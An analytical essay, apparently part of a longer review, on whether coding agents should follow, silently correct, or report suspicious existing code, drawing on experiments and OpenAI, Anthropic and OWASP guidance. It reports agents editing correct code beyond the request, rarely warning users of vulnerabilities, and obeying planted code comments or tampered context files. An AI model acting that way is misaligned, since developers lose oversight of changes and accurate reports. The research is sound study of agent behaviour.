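A comment is the most direct evidence of why code looks the way it does, if it gives the reason. Cox quotes one from another OpenSSL file about the choice to "use the full array" even when the data filled only part of it. The comment shows that the developers did this deliberately, but not why. A comment can also be out of date. If the warehouse replaced its system last year, a note that it accepts only MD5 would now preserve a weakness that nobody needs. Comments can also be invented, as in the tests by Saebo and colleagues.

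A suppression marker makes a checking tool ignore a line. In Python, for example, `# nosec` silences the security scanner Bandit. The marker shows that somebody saw the warning and chose not to act on it, perhaps for a good reason or perhaps to save time. In OpenSSL, the `PURIFY` marker correctly identified the line in `RAND_bytes` as unnecessary, but it misled people about the line in `RAND_add`, which looked the same and had no marker. Cox thinks the marker probably made the OpenSSL developer assume both lines were unimportant.

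A test that expects a certain behaviour is good evidence that someone noticed it. But developers sometimes write tests by running the program and recording its output, including any bugs. A test that expects an MD5 checksum could protect the warehouse connection or merely record what the code did when the test was written. When Gloaguen and colleagues added a test showing that the reported bug was already fixed, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 73 percent of runs, up from 65 percent without the test. It still made unneeded edits in the other 27 percent.

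Commit history can show who introduced a strange line and what they said about it. In the stale-report test, Sonnet 4.6 looked at the history in 64 percent of the runs where it left the code alone and in 31 percent of the runs where it made an unneeded change. When the researchers deleted the history and also left the agent to install the software it needed, its success rate fell from 65 to 50 percent. But the answer was unusually easy to find in this test because the latest commit was the fix. In an old project, the latest commit to a line may have changed only its spacing.

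Even when a commit message clearly describes a security fix, the old version of a changed line was not necessarily unsafe. Ding and colleagues found that commits that fix a vulnerability often change harmless code nearby. They report that only 25 percent of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, which takes its labels from such commits, were actually vulnerable. Wu and colleagues found no significant copying of flaws, but they took their vulnerable examples from BigVul. If many of those examples contained no vulnerability, the models had no flaws to copy from them, which further weakens the null result.

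The remaining source is a person who knows the code. The Debian maintainer consulted one and got the wrong answer, partly because his message quoted the two lines without naming the functions that contained them. Cox believes that an OpenSSL developer who reviewed the diff would probably have noticed the mistake.

### What a wrong guess costs

When the evidence doesn't show whether suspicious code is deliberate, an agent has to act on a guess. To compare its options, suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.2 chance the code is deliberate. The loss is 50 for breaking deliberate code, 20 for leaving a real defect in place, and 1 for writing and reading a report, in whatever unit the developers prefer. The chance that everyone ignores the report is q.

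| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the code silently | 0.2 × 50 | 10 |
| Leave the code and say nothing | 0.8 × 20 | 16 |
| Leave the code and report it | 1 + 16 × q | 1 to 17 |

Reporting has the lowest loss of the three options when 1 + 16q is less than 10, that is, when q is below 9/16, or about 0.56. Above that, silent correction has a lower loss. An agent that reports many harmless oddities raises q for all its reports.

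The calculation assumes that correcting defective code always works, that an ignored report has the same result as silence, and that a report somebody reads always leads to the right outcome. The last assumption failed in the Debian case. Suppose developers give the wrong answer to one in ten of the reports they read, and so either break deliberate code or keep a defect. The average loss from a wrong answer is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, and the expected loss from reporting becomes 1 + 16q + 2.6 × (1 − q). Reporting then has the lowest expected loss only while q is below about 0.48.

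The other numbers matter at least as much. If the chance that the code is deliberate is 0.5, correcting it silently has an expected loss of 25 and leaving it without comment has an expected loss of 10, so reporting it is the best option until q reaches 0.9. If the chance is only 0.05, the expected loss from silent correction falls to 2.5, and reporting is better only if developers act on more than nine reports in ten. A model that often mistakes correct code for faulty code will tend to underestimate the chance that the code is fine, and so will correct it too often.

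The possible damage also varies greatly between pieces of code. For a key generator like OpenSSL's, the loss from breaking the code might be 500 instead of 50. Silent correction would then have an expected loss of 100, while the figure for reporting would still be at most 17. Yet agents in the experiments by Sun and colleagues rarely warned the user about a vulnerability, even in code they had just written.

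An agent can also correct the code and tell the developer. If a developer who reads the message always reverses a bad change before it does harm, the loss is 1 + 10q with the original numbers, which is less than with reporting alone. But a bad change is hard to recognize when it looks like an improvement, as it would with the warehouse checksums.

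## Published guidance on when agents should conform, correct or report

OpenAI tells its coding agent to follow a codebase's conventions, while Anthropic wants its models to point out bugs they notice without necessarily fixing them. Neither instruction settles what an agent should do when it writes new code beside insecure old code. Sun and colleagues address that case and recommend training models to prioritize security.

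### Texts for models, agents and developers

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training, so it should influence Claude in any harness. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized around five values on October 29, 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

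OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* is more specific to programming. It contains a starter prompt, a set of standing instructions for developers who build their own harness around a Codex model. (API Evangelist's listing dates the guide to February 24, 2026.)

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, describes the agents of 2026. It is for people who use agents, and many of its rules concern human review and automatic checks, which can work even when an agent ignores its instructions.

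These texts mostly leave the difference between new and existing code implicit. Sorted that way, their main instructions are:

| Source | Code the agent adds | Code already there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, starter prompt | Follow existing patterns and give a reason for diverging | Preserve intended behaviour; flag deliberate changes and add tests |
| Anthropic, constitution | Keep to unstated preferences, such as the user's programming language | Fix the requested bug and point out others |
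| OWASP | A named person reviews it and takes responsibility | Reviewers check any change outside the requested scope |
| Sun and colleagues | Give security priority over convention | Developers repair vulnerabilities before assigning new tasks |

### Follow the codebase

The starter prompt tells the agent to "follow existing patterns, helpers, naming, formatting, and localization; if you must diverge, state why." It also tells the agent to search for existing code before adding a helper function, and to reuse what it finds.

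Consistency makes a patch easier to check. If every endpoint in the web shop reports errors the same way, a reviewer can concentrate on what a new endpoint does differently, and the programs that call it need only one way to handle errors. Reuse also makes later repairs easier because developers only have to fix a shared function once.

Conforming also respects decisions the agent cannot see. Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee who receives an odd instruction, such as an airline's rule against discussing the weather with customers. The employee would assume the airline had a reason, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict flight delays. Anthropic is writing about instructions from businesses, but the reasoning also applies to strange code. A newcomer who finds MD5 in the warehouse connection should suspect there is a reason for it. Anthropic also wants Claude to give less benefit of the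 doubt as the potential harm grows, so this is a much weaker argument for copying a weak password hash.

The main objection to conforming is that it spreads flaws. Sun and colleagues argue that each piece of vulnerable code added to a codebase can become a template for later code, so the least careful contributor may set the standard for the most capable agents. Their experiments cover only one step of this process, so the long-term decline they warn of is a prediction.

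Their results for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough calculation. The agent failed in 9 percent of its attempts beside secure C and C++ code and in 58 percent beside insecure code. Treat all these failures as vulnerabilities, and suppose that a share f of a project's similar code is insecure and that the agent reads one piece of it at random. The expected share of vulnerable code in its additions is

0.09 × (1 − f) + 0.58 × f = 0.09 + 0.49f

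This equals f when f is about 0.18. Below that level, the agent's additions are on average less secure than the existing code, and above it they are more secure. The insecure share would therefore settle near 18 percent, although the number of flaws would keep growing with the project. If the agent reads two pieces and one insecure piece is enough to mislead it, the share would settle near 41 percent. The tasks favoured copying, so neither figure is a forecast. They suggest that copying alone need not make a codebase steadily worse, but can keep a large share of its code insecure.

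The agents wrote more secure code when the surrounding code was secure, so a defender of conforming can argue that the problem is the old code, and that conforming will spread good patterns once developers repair it. But developers can't repair a flaw until someone knows about it. The starter prompt lets an agent diverge from existing patterns but doesn't explain when it must, and an agent that overlooks a missing bounds check has no reason to diverge.

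Its wording also resembles the request to follow existing style, which made agents more sensitive to insecure code. Sun and colleagues varied the task prompt but not the harness's standing instructions, so some of the copying in their default condition may come from instructions of this kind.

### Never write known-unsafe code

One view is that an agent should never add a pattern it knows is unsafe, whatever the surrounding code looks like. An attacker can exploit a weak password hash whether or not it matches the rest of the project, and the customers who would suffer had no say in the project's conventions. Sun and colleagues come closest to this view when they recommend that training prioritize secure implementation.

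A strict rule is also easy to check. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but it accepts that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences. OWASP is strict about outdated packages and wants a project's automatic checks to reject any package with known vulnerabilities, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code that uses it.

The rule covers only code that the agent writes, but following it can widen the change. A password reset that uses Argon2id requires a change to the login function and, in Python, an additional package. OWASP warns developers not to install packages on an AI tool's suggestion without checking them. The rule may also override the owner's wishes. An agent that refuses to write code that uses MD5 cannot add a new type of warehouse message, and one that refuses to write code vulnerable to SQL injection cannot add an exercise to the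 practice website.

Some of this comes from wording the rule badly. "Never use MD5" forbids the warehouse checksum, which "never protect passwords with a fast hash" would allow. The agent can also choose the safe option that needs the fewest other changes. Python's standard library includes PBKDF2, so the reset feature can use a suitable hash without a new package.

The login function still has to change, but this is part of the task. In its starter prompt, OpenAI tells the agent to cover "all relevant surfaces so behavior stays consistent across the application." The agent should mention the change, because the developer asked only for a reset feature. OWASP warns that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss edits elsewhere. It calls this the most common review failure with coding agents but gives no figures.

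The practice website is a harder case because its owner wants insecure code. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Anthropic wants it to voice its concerns and then try to do what the user asked. An exception for such clear requests makes the rule a strong default, which is probably the strongest version that someone could defend. The exception does not apply when a developer only asks for a search page, even if every other page in the project is vulnerable to SQL injection.

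### Leave decisions about existing code to the user

An agent can follow harmless conventions, avoid unsafe ones in its own code, and report problems in existing code instead of fixing them. Anthropic gives the clearest support for reporting. It reasons that a user who asks for one fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix) other bugs it notices."

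The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) offers more general support. It lists ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October 2026 update made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle and clarified the guidance on authorization. An agent that replaced the warehouse checksum during a password task would cause such a side effect.

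Infobae also describes an example from the new edition in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use preferences the person mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. A coding agent could do the same with its guesses about old code, by telling the developer that it assumed the MD5 password hashes were a defect and used a slow hash in the new function.

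Reporting is useful because developers may know things the agent cannot find out, such as what the warehouse accepts. With the illustrative penalties for suspicious code, reporting had the lowest penalty unless readers ignored about half the reports. Reporting also fits OWASP's requirement that a named person take responsibility for each AI-written change, since nobody can take responsibility for a login change without knowing about the old hashes involved.

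In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, however, agents rarely warned users about vulnerabilities. Standing instructions may partly explain this. OpenAI's starter prompt includes instructions to explain the change and suggest any natural next steps in a "very concise" final message, but none to list flaws in nearby code.

For reviews, by contrast, the same prompt tells the agent to look for bugs and risks and list them in order of severity, with the file and line. A harness could require a short list of this kind after every task. The list would put MD5 used for passwords above MD5 used for cache keys, which might not need to be mentioned at all. No experiment described so far has tested whether requiring such a list would make agents report more or developers read more of what they report.

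OWASP recommends that specific reviewers approve changes to sensitive files and that automatic checks flag unexpected edits. Neither safeguard applies when an agent only warns about code it left alone, because no file changes. To keep such warnings from going unread, a team would have to send them somewhere that requires a response, such as its issue tracker.

Even then, an agent can report only what it notices. Anthropic's instruction covers bugs that Claude notices and does not extend to searching the project for others. An instruction to report problems would not have helped in the OpenSC task if GPT-5.6 Sol never recognized the missing check.

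### Where the instructions conflict

OpenAI's starter prompt contains parts of all three approaches. It instructs the agent to follow existing patterns, to give a reason for diverging from them, and to avoid broad error handlers and fallbacks that make a failure look like a success. In a project where every function hides its errors, the agent cannot follow the existing pattern without breaking the error-handling rule. The instruction to give a reason suggests that the agent may diverge in this case, but the prompt does not specify which instruction has priority.

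The prompt also discourages questions. It tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions and to end every run with "a concrete edit or an explicit blocker plus a targeted question." When a bug report is about code that already works, the best result is an explanation that nothing needs to change, which fits neither ending. Agents in the stale-report experiment already tended to edit correct code, and this instruction might make them do so more often.

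OpenAI developed the prompt partly on internal tests that rewarded a "bias for action", and notes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. A request is ambiguous in this sense when the agent cannot tell a defect from a deliberate exception and the answer affects what it has to write.

OpenAI describes a similar tension in explaining its approach to the Model Spec. Agents have to fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects." The web shop developer who asks for a reset feature leaves the choice of hash to the agent, but changing how the shop uses MD5 elsewhere goes beyond filling in a detail.

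Sometimes two texts in a project disagree. For example, a context file may require MD5 for warehouse messages while an old code comment forbids it everywhere. Codex inserts each AGENTS.md file into the conversation as a user message, so the model should treat its contents as instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not commands. An agent following both practices would obey the context file and mention the contradicting comment to the developer. Saebo and colleagues found that two small models often followed such comments instead when privacy or security was at stake.

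Context files are therefore a good place to record deliberate exceptions. OpenAI recommends including engineering conventions and "do-not rules" in these files. Codex reads them from the project's root folder down to the folder it is working in, and later files override earlier ones. If the root file bans MD5 and a file in the warehouse folder permits it, an agent started in the root folder automatically receives only the ban, so the shop should put the exception next to the ban in the root file.

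A context-file rule that requires MD5 should also give the reason. OWASP advises teams to audit context files for instructions that weaken security, because anyone who can edit these files can steer the agent. Without a stated reason, the MD5 rule would look like one of those instructions, and an auditor might remove it.

General principles give less help in such cases. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The documents also describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic makes a similar admission about its constitution.

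### What Sun and colleagues recommend, and what they tested

Sun and colleagues describe the underlying problem as deciding when consistency with existing code is appropriate and when security requires a departure from it. They divide the work among the companies that train models, the developers of harnesses and the developers who use them:

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Support from their experiments |
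|---|---|---|
| Train models on many tasks with vulnerable existing code, and teach them to give security priority | Model developers | None; they trained no models |
| Write default instructions that encourage secure practice and critical reading of existing code | Harness developers | Partial; they tested similar sentences in the task prompt |
| Add a review stage after the agent has written its code | Harness developers | Partial; agents often found their bugs, but did not go on to repair them |
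| Add a security reminder to each request | Software developers | Direct; it helped but did not close the gap |
| Repair existing vulnerabilities before assigning new tasks | Software developers | Indirect; agents did better where the related code was secure |

Sun and colleagues' training proposal addresses the cause by teaching models how much weight to give to code, tool output, and the instructions of users and harnesses. It could go wrong if the training tasks are too uniform. A model that sees vulnerable neighbouring code in every task might learn to distrust all existing code, including deliberate exceptions. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in agents that edit code that is already correct, because most training tasks require an edit. A sensible mix of tasks would also include secure projects and strange code that has to stay as it is, though nobody has shown what proportions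 would work.

The evidence on harness defaults comes from sentences that the researchers added to individual requests. They might work less well among a harness's many other instructions, particularly if one tells the agent to follow existing patterns. Caution also reduced the benefit agents got from secure code, so a permanent warning could do some harm in well-maintained projects.

The review stage is promising, but Sun and colleagues did not test repairs or run reviews on sound code. Suppose an agent writes 100 functions and half are vulnerable. If a review finds 70 percent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound ones, it flags 35 vulnerable functions and 10 sound ones. The agent would then have to fix the 35 without damaging the 10. A test of the full stage would have to measure both the repairs and any damage to sound code, and include code that only looks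 wrong.

Repairing old code first has the best support, since the experiments tested it directly. But the researchers knew where the relevant code was and edited it by hand. Developers often don't know which parts of a project are vulnerable, and repairing everything before each task would be impractical. Since agents mainly copied the kinds of flaws that could occur in the new task, developers could start with the code most similar to that task. For the password reset, that is the shop's password hashing.
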